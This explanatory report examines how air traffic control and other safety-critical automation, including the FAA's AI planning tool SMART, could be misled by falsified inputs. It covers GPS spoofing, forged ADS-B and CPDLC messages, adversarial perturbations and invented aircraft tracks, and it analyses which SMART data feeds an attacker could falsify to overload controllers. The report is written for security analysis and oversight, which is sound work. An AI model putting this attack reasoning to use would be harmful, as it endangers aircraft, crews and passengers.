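# AI in air traffic control and other safety-critical infrastructure: can it be trusted when its inputs are manipulated?

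## How air traffic is tracked, and how a system can be fed false information

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in order through shared airspace and in and out of airports. In the United States, controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Most air traffic control software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some newer software instead uses models trained on past data or in simulation, and similar models are starting to be used to control road traffic and electricity grids.

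All this software, whether hand-written or learned, acts on reports about distant objects. A controller's screen shows an aircraft because a sensor or radio message reported one. If someone falsifies that report before the software reads it (a manipulated input), the software can work as designed and still produce a dangerous result.

### Who keeps aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. These layers differ mainly in how long before a possible collision they act.

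Flow planners do the strategic work. In Europe, they start planning seven days or more before the day of operations and refine the plan over the six days before it, according to EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025). They compare the traffic they expect with the number of flights that controllers can handle. If demand still exceeds that number after they have used the spare capacity, they hold flights on the ground by assigning departure times, but they do not steer aircraft.

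Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation, over a span of minutes. The distance depends on how precisely they know each aircraft's position. SKYbrary's *Surveillance*, a page on an aviation safety reference site, explains that they can use 3 or 5 miles with radar or a similar system. Without it, they may have to space aircraft ten minutes apart, which is 80 nautical miles for a jet flying at 480 nautical miles an hour. Modern traffic levels depend on the closer spacing, so bad surveillance data reduces capacity even when it hurts nobody. Pilots follow the controllers' instructions and also look out of the window when visibility allows.

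TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, first warns the crew of nearby traffic 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Then, 15 to 35 seconds before that point, it tells them to climb or descend, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022).

ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) requires that collision avoidance, the last layer of protection, not depend on the components that provide separation, since it exists for when they have failed. TCAS meets this requirement only in part. It works without a controller or ground radar, but it locates other aircraft by interrogating their transponders, which also answer ground radar. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues, 2016) points out that TCAS inherits the weaknesses of those transponder messages. The two layers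 are therefore independent if a radar breaks, but much less so if someone forges transponder replies.

### Where the picture comes from

For each source of position data, it matters whether the aircraft must carry working equipment and whether its position is calculated on the ground or on board.

| Source | How the position arises | What rests on the aircraft's own report | Typical update |
|---|---|---|---|
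| Primary radar | A ground antenna times the echo of its own pulse off the aircraft's body | Nothing, but it gives no identity or altitude | About 10 seconds en route, 5 to 6 near airports |
| Secondary radar | A ground antenna interrogates the transponder, then uses the reply's delay and direction | Identity and altitude | As for primary radar |
| Multilateration | Several ground receivers compare when the same transponder signal reached them | Identity and altitude | Often every second |
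| ADS-B | The aircraft works out its own position, normally from satellite navigation, and broadcasts it | Everything | Every second or faster |

Primary radar is the hardest of these to deceive because it doesn't rely on messages from aircraft, but some countries no longer have it. Strohmeier and colleagues write that where it is still in civil use, it serves mostly to detect the rare aircraft whose transponder has failed.

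Multilateration calculates an aircraft's position from the times at which its signal reaches several receivers, so it can locate the transmitter even if the position in the message is false. Suppose an aircraft at an unknown position p transmits at an unknown time t₀. Receiver i, at a known position rᵢ, picks up the signal at tᵢ = t₀ + |p − rᵢ|/c, where c is the speed of light. Subtracting one receiver's time from another's removes t₀ and gives tᵢ − tⱼ = (|p − rᵢ| − |p − rⱼ|)/c, which confines the aircraft to a curved surface. Four receivers give three such equations for the three coordinates of p.

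Four observers are a bare minimum, though. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a simulation study in which drones locate suspicious transmitters, found that four observers were often poorly positioned and produced large errors. Strohmeier and colleagues add that working systems still take identity and altitude from the message, and that a well-coordinated attacker could in principle falsify the arrival times too.

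ADS-B is the cheap, fast option, but it can be wrong in two ways. First, the broadcast carries no authentication, so the message alone does not show whether the aircraft it describes exists. Second, a real aircraft with an honest crew can broadcast a false position because its satellite navigation receiver has a false one. A digital signature on the message would help with the first problem but not the second.

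Much of the rest therefore depends on satellite navigation, or GNSS (GPS is the American system). Its signals are very weak when they arrive and have no encryption or authentication, and most devices accept whatever they receive, according to *GPS Interference*, the record of a briefing at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aircraft get the time from GNSS as well as their position. A wrong clock can make an aircraft discard text messages from controllers, and some ground systems also rely on GNSS for timing.

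Those text messages travel over CPDLC (controller–pilot data link communications), in which both sides mostly pick from set phrases. This removes mishearing, a hazard on crowded voice channels. Neither CPDLC nor voice radio has a way to verify the sender, but a forged text is harder to spot than an impostor on the radio, whose voice tends to sound unfamiliar. That advantage of voice is shrinking. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists AI voice cloning among the threats to air taxis. When Strohmeier and colleagues surveyed 242 aviation people, mostly pilots and controllers, fewer than one in ten knew that CPDLC lacked authentication, and about 60% of controllers wrongly believed that transponder messages had built-in security. The percentages are rough, because the survey is a decade old and the respondents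 were volunteers, but they give little reason to rely on people to notice forgeries.

### Four ways to corrupt an input

Jamming drowns out a signal so that receivers cannot pick it up, while spoofing supplies a counterfeit that the receiver accepts as real. For GNSS, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, rates spoofing as the greater risk, because crews usually notice at once when a signal disappears but may take much longer to notice that it is wrong. Neither is rare. EASA (2026) listed 43 regions of airspace as affected by interference in the week to 25 November.

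Injecting false messages is a form of spoofing that fakes data instead of a raw signal. An attacker might send a clearance that no controller issued, or a position report for an aircraft that does not exist. False data can also come from sources other than radio, and Ghazanfari and colleagues list corrupted navigation databases and poisoned data feeds from cloud services.

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an input so that a particular model gives a wrong answer. Formally, the model f is usually assumed to give the right answer f(x) on an unaltered input x, and the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The input could be a camera image or a list of distances and speeds. Some perturbations are small everywhere, while others are obvious but cover only a small area, such as the printed patches that can hide an aircraft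 from a camera-based detector.

Hand-written rules have sensitive points too. Part of TCAS's logic tests whether another aircraft will be close within a time limit, which is 35 seconds en route according to SKYbrary. In a simplified version of this test, the time is the distance divided by the closing speed. An intruder closing at 600 knots covers one nautical mile every six seconds, so at 5.9 miles it is 35.4 seconds away and fails the test, while at 5.8 miles it is 34.8 seconds away and passes. Falsifying the distance by a tenth of a mile therefore flips the result, but only for an aircraft already at the limit, where either answer is defensible. A trained network has no written limit, and its output may flip at points that look unremarkable to an engineer, which are the points an attacker searches for.

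Inventing an entire aircraft is a different problem from slightly altering real data. It adds a track with a believable speed and height, which makes the input very different from the honest one. Software that responds by ordering a climb has made no error, because climbing would be right if the track were real. A proof that a model's output holds steady under every change smaller than ε is valuable, but it offers no protection against an invented aircraft. Comparing two sensors may expose the invented aircraft but miss a perturbation that fits within the sensors' ordinary disagreement. Research on "robustness" often covers only small changes, and its results do not carry over to invented traffic.

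An attacker can also make a real aircraft appear to follow a false path. Strohmeier and colleagues describe published attacks that suppress an aircraft's genuine broadcasts and substitute altered ones, so that ground stations receive the wrong position.

### From measurement to action

Air traffic control, traffic lights and power grids follow the same loop. Sensors and messages produce a measurement, y, which imperfectly reflects the true state of the world, x. Software combines measurements into an estimate of the true state, x̂. A rule, a person or a trained model uses the estimate to make a decision, u. A person or machine carries out u, which changes the true state, and the loop repeats. At a road junction, the state is the queue at each approach, and the decision is which light turns green. In a power grid, the state is the voltages and power flows.

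An attacker can interfere at nearly every stage. A counterfeit satellite signal or a patch in front of a camera corrupts a measurement at the sensor, while an injected position report corrupts the data in transit. A tampered obstacle database corrupts the estimate the system builds from those measurements, without affecting any sensor. A forged clearance, or a false command on a drone's control link, enters after the decision and bypasses the model, so improving the model is no defence. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) sorts attacks on drones similarly, into hardware, software, communications and sensors.

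Most defences work at the stage where the system estimates an aircraft's position, but the standard ones are designed for random errors rather than deliberate ones. Averaging many measurements works well against random noise because the errors tend to cancel, but deliberately false data can push the estimate in the same direction every time. In the drone simulations of *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a planner that trusted every position broadcast had more near mid-air collisions under spoofing than one that tried to detect and locate the false transmitter. Nobody has shown that difference in real flight, but its direction is what one would expect.

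The last arrow, from action back to the true state, shows how bad data becomes a physical danger. An aircraft that climbs to avoid a false aircraft may climb towards a real one. EASA reports similar cases from actual operations, in which false GNSS data set off "pull up" terrain warnings and some crews climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers.

### Advice and control

A false input travels further round the loop when the system has more authority, meaning that more of its output takes effect without a person's approval.

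SMART, an AI tool in use across US airspace, gives planning advice. People have hours or days to question a plan, and controllers still separate the aircraft regardless of the plan. Strohmeier and colleagues therefore see no immediate safety concern in corrupted long-term flow data. That seems right, but flow planning exists partly to keep controllers from being overloaded, and a plan based on false demand data could overload them.

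Real-time advice goes to a person who must act within minutes or seconds. Examples are a conflict alert on a controller's screen and, formally, a TCAS instruction. In practice, a pilot who receives a TCAS instruction has perhaps 25 seconds, is trained to respond, and has no independent view of the threat in cloud, while the rules forbid controllers to interfere. Advice that nobody has time to check works much like control, so the label "advice" is a poor guide to how much damage a false input could do.

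Under direct control, the system's output moves the machine. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), most detection equipment used with drones shows traffic to an operator, who then steers away, but some drones carry software that manoeuvres by itself. Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) favour automated separation in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA paper, but concede that, for aircraft in general, US regulations contain no basis for authorising it without a pilot or controller as backup. The controller currently remains accountable even when the technology fails.

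### What trust would require

A system whose inputs can be falsified deserves trust when there is evidence that harm stays acceptably rare against a specified attacker. The acceptable rate of harm should be a number. Wing and colleagues propose a maximum rate of lost separation per flight hour, derived from a tolerable rate of near mid-air collisions. They also acknowledge that nobody has quantified the collision risk that remains with today's controllers and pilots, which makes it harder to test whether a system is as safe as a human. The description of the attacker should cover which inputs they can falsify, how many at once, for how long, and what they know about the software, because a claim of security can't be proved wrong without these details.

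A model's average accuracy on honest data doesn't show how it will perform under attack. Suppose a model handles 99.99% of a million recorded encounters correctly and fails on the other 100. In ordinary traffic, those 100 situations come up rarely and at random, but an attacker who can reproduce just one of them can cause the failure on demand. The recordings also contain no invented aircraft, so the score doesn't measure how the model responds to them.

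Aviation has traditionally relied on redundancy, which has a similar gap. If two sources each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently, both will fail together once in 100 million hours. That calculation works for parts that wear out, but it doesn't apply when one person sets out to falsify both sources. Strohmeier and colleagues found that existing procedures cover faulty equipment but assume that nobody has deliberately altered the information.

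A record without accidents is not enough to show that a system can be trusted. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the trade body of air traffic control providers, warns that years without accidents give limited insight into the risks that controllers manage daily. Even without an attacker, n hours with no accident show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/n per hour, so demonstrating a rate below one accident per 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without one. That bound also assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. For most of aviation's history, interfering convincingly with its radio systems took military resources or inside knowledge, but Strohmeier and colleagues judged that by 2016 it no longer required either.

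## SMART, the AI planning tool used across US airspace

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories, predicts where there will be more flights than the available space and staff can handle, then suggests different routes or departure times. It only gives advice, mostly before aircraft take off, so several people would have to miss false data before it endangered anyone. But SMART is used throughout US airspace, while most of the learned systems that researchers have attacked exist only in simulation.

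The FAA bought SMART in June 2026 from Air Space Intelligence, a start-up, under a 12-year contract worth $875 million, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). Palantir and Thales, both much bigger companies, reportedly lost out, according to FLYING's *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management*.

Several airlines already used the start-up's software. Rose (2026) reported for NPR, in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, that Alaska Airlines adopted the company's Flyways tool in 2021. Alaska's dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, choose among the routes it suggests. The airline credits the tool with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. Rose also reported that sceptics doubt it can scale up from airline dispatchers to the whole country. Their doubt seems fair, because an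 airline only has to improve its own flights, while the FAA has to share limited airspace among everyone's.

The FAA switched on SMART in a "limited mode" on 21 September, in the airspace around Washington's three main airports (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" it and said travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

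### How SMART fits into flow management

The contract covers two products, according to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's award announcement. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) is the new backbone for the FAA's Command Center, which balances traffic against capacity nationwide, and SMART is an enhancement within FMDS. FMDS uses flight plans, airline schedules and real-time position updates to estimate current and future traffic in each part of the country. SMART uses the same data, together with weather and airport capacity, to find conflicts between schedules before flights depart.

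The FAA wanted a single platform because its planners were working across separate systems. The June announcement describes staff using numerous screens and spreadsheets to gather data from them. Bryan Bedford, who runs the agency, told the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that the present way of managing traffic is "chaotic".

Most of SMART's advice is for planning ahead. Officials hope to predict airspace conditions up to six months in advance, according to FLYING's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. The platform also works on much shorter timescales. The FAA expects FMDS to use real-time predictions to produce local reroutes around severe weather, and Bedford said at the launch that staff were already making "subtle trajectory changes". People have much less time to check the data behind a reroute around a thunderstorm than the data behind a plan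 for next week.

### From data to decision

Suppose forecasters expect late-afternoon storms over Virginia. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It shows that one block of airspace will have more flights than its controllers can handle, and it suggests rerouting some of the flights.

Four groups of people then deal with the suggestion, in a sequence that Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes for the aviation news site AVweb:

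1. FAA specialists in Washington study the output and choose what to forward.
2. The Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, receives their recommendations and sends them to individual air traffic facilities.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to carry them out.
4. Controllers handle the resulting traffic and remain responsible for separation.

At the launch, Duffy said it is "always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America". On this description, he is right about who has authority, because SMART cannot move an aircraft and people can drop a suggestion at any of the first three steps. But people can reject a bad plan only if they can tell that it is bad, which depends partly on where each of them gets their information.

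### What a falsified stream could do

Nobody has reported an attack on SMART's data, so what one could achieve is a matter of analysis from the published design.

A flow planner suggests changes when demand on a piece of airspace is forecast to exceed capacity. An attacker who wants to overload controllers can make demand look smaller than it is or capacity look larger. An attacker who just wants delays can do the reverse. The main data streams differ in which of the two estimates they affect and in who would be likely to notice tampering.

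| Falsified stream | What SMART might suggest | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Detours around a storm that isn't there, or a full schedule through one that is | Airline dispatchers and pilots with their own weather information |
| Airline schedules | Extra flights through airspace that is already busy, or needless delays | The airlines whose flights are missing or invented |
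| Aircraft positions | Changes based on arrival times that are wrong, usually by minutes | Controllers, who have their own surveillance displays |
| Controller staffing | More traffic than the people on shift can handle, or needless limits | Managers at the facility concerned |

Take a sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles, and suppose it can accept 40 flights an hour and has 38 scheduled. If someone removes 8 of them from the schedule feed, the planner sees 30 flights and room for 10 more. Should people accept a suggestion to fill that room, 48 flights will arrive in an hour that can take 40. If the attacker instead adds 8 flights that don't exist, the planner sees 46 and suggests moving or delaying 6 real ones for nothing. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for any sector near its limit.)

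False schedules should be easiest to sustain long before departure. As departure approaches, airlines file flight plans and aircraft push back from the gate, so the real demand starts to show in other data. The attacker would have to falsify that data too, or the error would shrink.

Position data is probably the least useful stream to attack, even though it is the one most exposed to GNSS spoofing. A jet flying at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles in five minutes, so a position that is wrong by 40 miles, a huge error for a controller, moves the predicted arrival by only five minutes. A plan that counts flights by the hour will often come out the same. Interference across a wide region could shift many flights at once and have more effect, but by then controllers and pilots would have a more urgent problem than the plan. (On the day SMART launched, GAO published an audit that found gaps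 in the FAA's defences against spoofing and jamming.)

Staffing is the opposite case, because few people outside a facility know how many controllers have turned up for work. So specialists in Washington and Warrenton would have little reason to doubt a false figure. The local manager would immediately spot a false figure for today's shift, but might not notice one at all in a plan for next month.

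The specialists in Washington should catch crude falsifications, such as a major airport with no departures on a weekday morning. Subtler ones are harder to catch because the specialists see the traffic as SMART presents it. The Command Center is supposed to provide a second check, but if it relies on FMDS, of which SMART is a part, both groups may be looking at the same false data. Their agreement would then be little evidence that the data is accurate.

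Airlines will provide a more independent check in some respects, since they know their own schedules, but the FAA also wants them to plan from the same data. Its fact sheet, FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planned real-time picture that airlines and the agency would share, replacing the different sources they use today. That should prevent a lot of honest confusion, but it also removes an accidental safeguard, because a mismatch between two separate systems is one way people discover that one of them is wrong.

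Local managers are the first people in the sequence who can compare the plan with what is happening around them, but each sees only part of the plan. Five facilities might each accept a small reroute that looks harmless, and together send too much traffic to a sixth.

Controllers would then see real aircraft on displays that do not depend on SMART, and could start refusing traffic. A facility can order a local ground stop, which holds departures at their airports, if the effects stay inside its own area and it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes. It must notify the Command Center first and needs approval to extend the stop, under the FAA's standing orders (*Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*). The most likely result of a successful attack is therefore delay. A collision would also require an overloaded controller to make a mistake and the cockpit collision warnings to fail.

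An attacker might achieve more with small errors than with one large one. Traffic and weather forecasts are often wrong, and staff will normally blame a poor forecast on the storm or the model before they suspect tampering. Someone who made one region look slightly busier than it was could waste fuel and time for months. Records of which suggestions staff rejected, and why, would help to expose that pattern. Lawmakers have asked the FAA whether it keeps such records.

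### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the national expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country. The technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the stop lasted from about 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. Duffy said that radar data and communication with aircraft had become inconsistent, though neither failed completely. By 7:05 p.m., at least 827 flights had diverted.

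Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing telecommunications network rather than SMART, which the timing had made an obvious suspect. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said there was no sign so far of a cyberattack or of interference by AI, though the investigation was still under way. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network had caused a reboot and then a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

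Duffy ruled out SMART, saying it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process surveillance data for controllers near airports and en route. This is a good reason to think faulty SMART output did not corrupt anyone's radar picture. It less fully rules out a role for SMART in the failure officials described, which was in the network underneath those systems. A new service that draws on 200 data streams could in principle add load to a network without connecting to a controller's display. There is no evidence that SMART did so, and a botched update would be enough to explain the crash.

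The isolation that Duffy described protects controllers' displays from SMART but doesn't keep bad data out of SMART. If SMART was receiving position updates that afternoon, some may have come from the radars whose data had become inconsistent. Comparing its forecasts during those hours with what aircraft actually did would test how it handles bad input, although the errors were accidental rather than deliberate.

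### Early results

The FAA said that by 10 November SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes, which saved an average of about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. Together, they saved about 30 hours of flying and 14,400 gallons, with an average of between three and four flights rerouted a day.

These numbers are small for a contract of this size, but SMART had been running for only seven weeks, in one region and in a limited mode. The larger problem is that an average over the flights SMART helped to reroute doesn't show how many suggestions people rejected, or whether the accepted ones delayed other flights. It is also unclear what baseline the FAA used to calculate the savings. A forecast of how long the original route would have taken is a weaker baseline than flight times on similar days without SMART.

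Measurements of the time and fuel SMART saves, however accurate, do not show how it performs on false data, because they come from days when, as far as anyone knows, nobody had manipulated the data. They are still reasonable measures of whether SMART is worth having, since its purpose, as Wilkinson noted at the launch, is to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

### The dispute over testing

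On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is close to Washington, called for the FAA to suspend it. A conversation with Bedford then eased some of Beyer's worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). But a week later, Beyer helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking for a pause.

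In their letter of 9 October, the lawmakers criticized the process behind the launch (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluation or test report, and they objected to a trial in the airspace where a midair collision killed 67 people in January 2025. They had heard from "several sources" that front-line safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all, and they warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated advice. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that they wanted answers by 19 October.

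Among other things, they asked which AI models SMART uses, how it performs with degraded data, whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and what would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation. They also asked whether the Transportation Department treats SMART as "high-impact" AI. Under a White House budget office memorandum, that label covers AI used in traffic control systems and requires testing before deployment, an independent review and operator training. Because a plan affects controllers' workload, it is hard to separate a planning tool from a traffic control system, though the FAA might argue that SMART is only the former.

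On 13 October most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to audit the FAA's safety risk management for SMART and the measures the agency uses to judge the tool, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. They worried, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination may be the wrong concern, because it is mainly a fault of models that generate text. The FAA describes SMART as predictive AI, which is more likely to produce a plausible but wrong forecast, and Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing which models SMART uses.

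The FAA expanded SMART nationally 40 days before the 90-day evaluation was due to end, and its announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. A third letter followed on 24 November from 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee. They called SMART "largely untested" and asked what data the FAA had used to validate it and what would keep air traffic control running if it failed, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. The letter also mentioned reports of possible retaliation by the FAA against staff who had questioned the speed of the rollout on safety grounds. Those reports remain allegations, but the FAA's safety case depends on people objecting when a recommendation looks wrong, which is harder to rely on if staff fear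 the consequences.

Chris Sununu, who heads the trade group Airlines for America, welcomed the contract in June and said SMART would make traffic more efficient while keeping safety standards. By September, some airline officials thought the tool was not yet ready to transform flight operations, according to press reports that the lawmakers cited. Their concern was about the launch date, so it doesn't contradict Sununu's support for the idea. The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA had consulted the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, and met its bargaining obligations before the launch.

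The FAA and Duffy have answered these criticisms with essentially one argument: SMART supplies information, people decide what to do with it, and controllers keep aircraft apart as they did before. Bedford told Reuters he expects the better information to be "transformational", according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. The argument is a strong answer to the fear that software will steer aircraft into each other, but a weaker one to the lawmakers, who mostly asked for evidence that the information is good.

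*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Larsen's group set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, so it may have replied privately. News coverage into early December does not appear to mention a reply.

There also appears to be no public report of how the FAA validated SMART or tested its security. The agency may well have done both, and it would have good reason to keep some details of a security test private. It could still publish which data feeds the testers falsified, by how much, and how often the specialists noticed. Lawmakers came closest to asking for this when they asked about "degraded data", but tests on missing or noisy feeds could fully answer that question without including any deliberately falsified ones.

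## GPS spoofing of aircraft and the 2026 audit of US defences

Attacks on SMART's data remain hypothetical, but fake satellite signals reach the ordinary, hand-written software on aircraft every day. Armed forces send most of these signals to misdirect missiles and drones, but airliners within range also receive them, according to a BBC World Service analysis carried in Oslobođenje's *Nevidljivo elektronsko ratovanje ometa vazdušni saobraćaj* (2026). The affected flights show how automation already in service responds to false position data.

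### One false position, followed through an aircraft

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. It measures an apparent distance ρᵢ = |p − sᵢ| + cb to each satellite i, where p is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's known position, b is the error in the receiver's clock and c is the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations, enough to find b and the three coordinates of p. Most receivers pick up more than four satellites and use the extra ones as a check, because a single faulty satellite gives a distance that doesn't fit the others.

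A spoofer can send a full set of counterfeit signals that all fit the same false position, p′, so the signals pass this check. The distance from the transmitter to the aircraft adds the same amount to every ρᵢ, so it changes b but not p′. Two aircraft 50 kilometres apart can therefore calculate the same false position from one transmitter.

Suppose the spoofed position p′ is three kilometres north of an airliner's true position. The flight management computer compares p′ with the planned route, and the autopilot turns south to correct an error that doesn't exist. When the map shows the aircraft back on its route, the aircraft is three kilometres south of the route. Many of these computers also use inertial navigation, which tracks movement by measuring the aircraft's accelerations, and some will reject a sudden jump in position. A slow drift is harder to reject because it can look like the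 inertial system's own error, which can grow by up to about two nautical miles an hour.

The fake signals can also set the aircraft's clock wrong. If the clock jumps an hour ahead, a new text clearance looks an hour old when it arrives, so the software may discard it.

The terrain warning computer looks up the aircraft's position on a stored map and compares the aircraft's height with the height of the ground there. If spoofing puts the false position in the mountains, the computer can issue a pull-up warning over flat land. Tanja Harter, who heads a European pilots' association, told the BBC that crews had received such warnings at about 11,000 metres. No mountain is that high, so a false position alone can't explain them. The computer was probably also using a false height, since some of these systems take height partly from GNSS. If the false position is over the sea, the crew may get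 no warning of a real hill ahead. Harter added that crews may have to switch off or ignore the warnings when the position is false, which removes the protection.

Finally, the aircraft broadcasts p′ over ADS-B, together with an estimate of its accuracy. Both come from the same receiver, so if the spoofing is done well, controllers and nearby aircraft can receive a false position that is marked as precise.

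### Why one false source looks like several

A pilot who doubts the map might check the terrain display and the second GNSS receiver, then ask a controller what ADS-B shows. These may all agree with the map because they depend on the same counterfeit signals.

Agreement between sources is evidence for a position only if they would be less likely to agree when that position is false. If the displays would agree whether or not the signals were genuine, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pilot should be as doubtful as before. By contrast, if radar had a one in 1,000 chance of placing the aircraft near p′ when it was really somewhere else, a match would multiply the odds that p′ is correct by about 1,000.

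Inertial navigation and ground radio beacons offer similar checks, but only while their data stays separate from GNSS. If a computer blends all three into one position, a GNSS error can distort the result. Artur Rodionov, a pilot at an Estonian charter company, once saw his displayed position jump more than 1,600 kilometres, from Lithuania to the North Sea. He told the BBC that the company's crews switch GPS off in areas known for interference. This keeps false positions out of the aircraft's other navigation systems.

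The same thing can happen on the ground. If crude tracking software gave equal weight to a correct radar position and an ADS-B position ten kilometres away, it would draw the aircraft five kilometres from its true position. Better software would reject one of the two, but it might reject the correct one.

### How often it happens

There is no single count of spoofed flights, and the published numbers measure different things. SkAI Data Services, an aviation consultancy, supplied the BBC with counts of affected flights. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, tracks lost signals, and *FAA Faces Electromagnetic Spectrum Security Gaps* (WMAL, 2026) gives the IATA figures that GAO cited. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) cites reports from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) of disruption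 in the United States.

| Body | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Regions of airspace with interference | 43 in the week to 25 November 2026 |
| SkAI, worldwide | Flights hit by spoofing or jamming | More than 800 a day on average in 2026, as of June |
| SkAI, Persian Gulf | Flights reporting spoofing | 14 in January 2026, 99 in February, 5,381 in March |
| SkAI, Baltic | Cases of spoofing | 17,243 in 2024, 59,447 in 2025 |
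| IATA | Lost satellite navigation signals, whatever the cause | Up from 28.1 to 60.1 per 1,000 since 2021 |
| AOPA | Reported GPS disruption events in the continental US | 4 in 2020, 50 in 2024, 40 in 2025 |

SkAI's counts are the most useful for measuring spoofing, though they don't show how many of those flights were in danger. The jump in the Gulf came after the US and Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February, so it may be a poor guide to an ordinary month.

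IATA's rate includes signals lost to space weather and equipment faults. It may also miss much spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still has a signal. WMAL gives the rate per 1,000 aircraft, although per 1,000 flights would make more sense. The count of American events can't be compared with SkAI's count of flights, because one event can affect hundreds of flights.

Interference may also be spreading to places where crews don't expect it. About 140 flights reportedly lost GPS off Britain in November, and Πογιατζή (2026), in *Ρωσία*, reports that a Russian warship some 300 kilometres from the coast is a possible but unconfirmed source.

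### Dallas, Estonia and New Mexico

In 2022, GPS interference around Dallas confused air traffic controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots switched to ground-based navigation and radar guidance, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a blog post from November 2026. The post calls the incident a spoofing attack but names no attacker. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026), an anonymous blog's summary of GAO's full audit, refers more cautiously to "signs of spoofing". The incident is therefore good evidence that GPS interference can disrupt a major American airport, but weaker evidence that the interference was deliberate.

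For comparison, WMAL reported that an ordinary fault, a severed fibre-optic cable serving a Philadelphia facility, led to more than 1,000 cancellations and 6,000 delays on the day GAO published the audit.

The BBC analysed a Royal Air Force flight carrying John Healey, the British defence secretary, over Estonia. The aircraft's transponder suddenly showed it about 300 kilometres away in Russia, moving at 11 kilometres an hour over a lake near St Petersburg. The crew used an older, less precise navigation system that runs alongside GPS, and the Ministry of Defence said the flight was never unsafe. More than 100 passenger aircraft received false positions in the same area that day, according to SkAI. *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says that Estonia and Finland blame Russia for GPS jamming in the region and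 that Moscow denies it.

Simple software could have caught this error by checking the jump in position and the speed. The BBC found that the jump took only seconds, and covering 300 kilometres in even ten seconds would mean flying at 108,000 kilometres an hour. No airliner flies as slowly as 11 kilometres an hour. Both checks would miss a false position a few kilometres away that moved at a normal speed.

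The third case, a fatal crash, involved jamming rather than spoofing. Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a King Air air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area. *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

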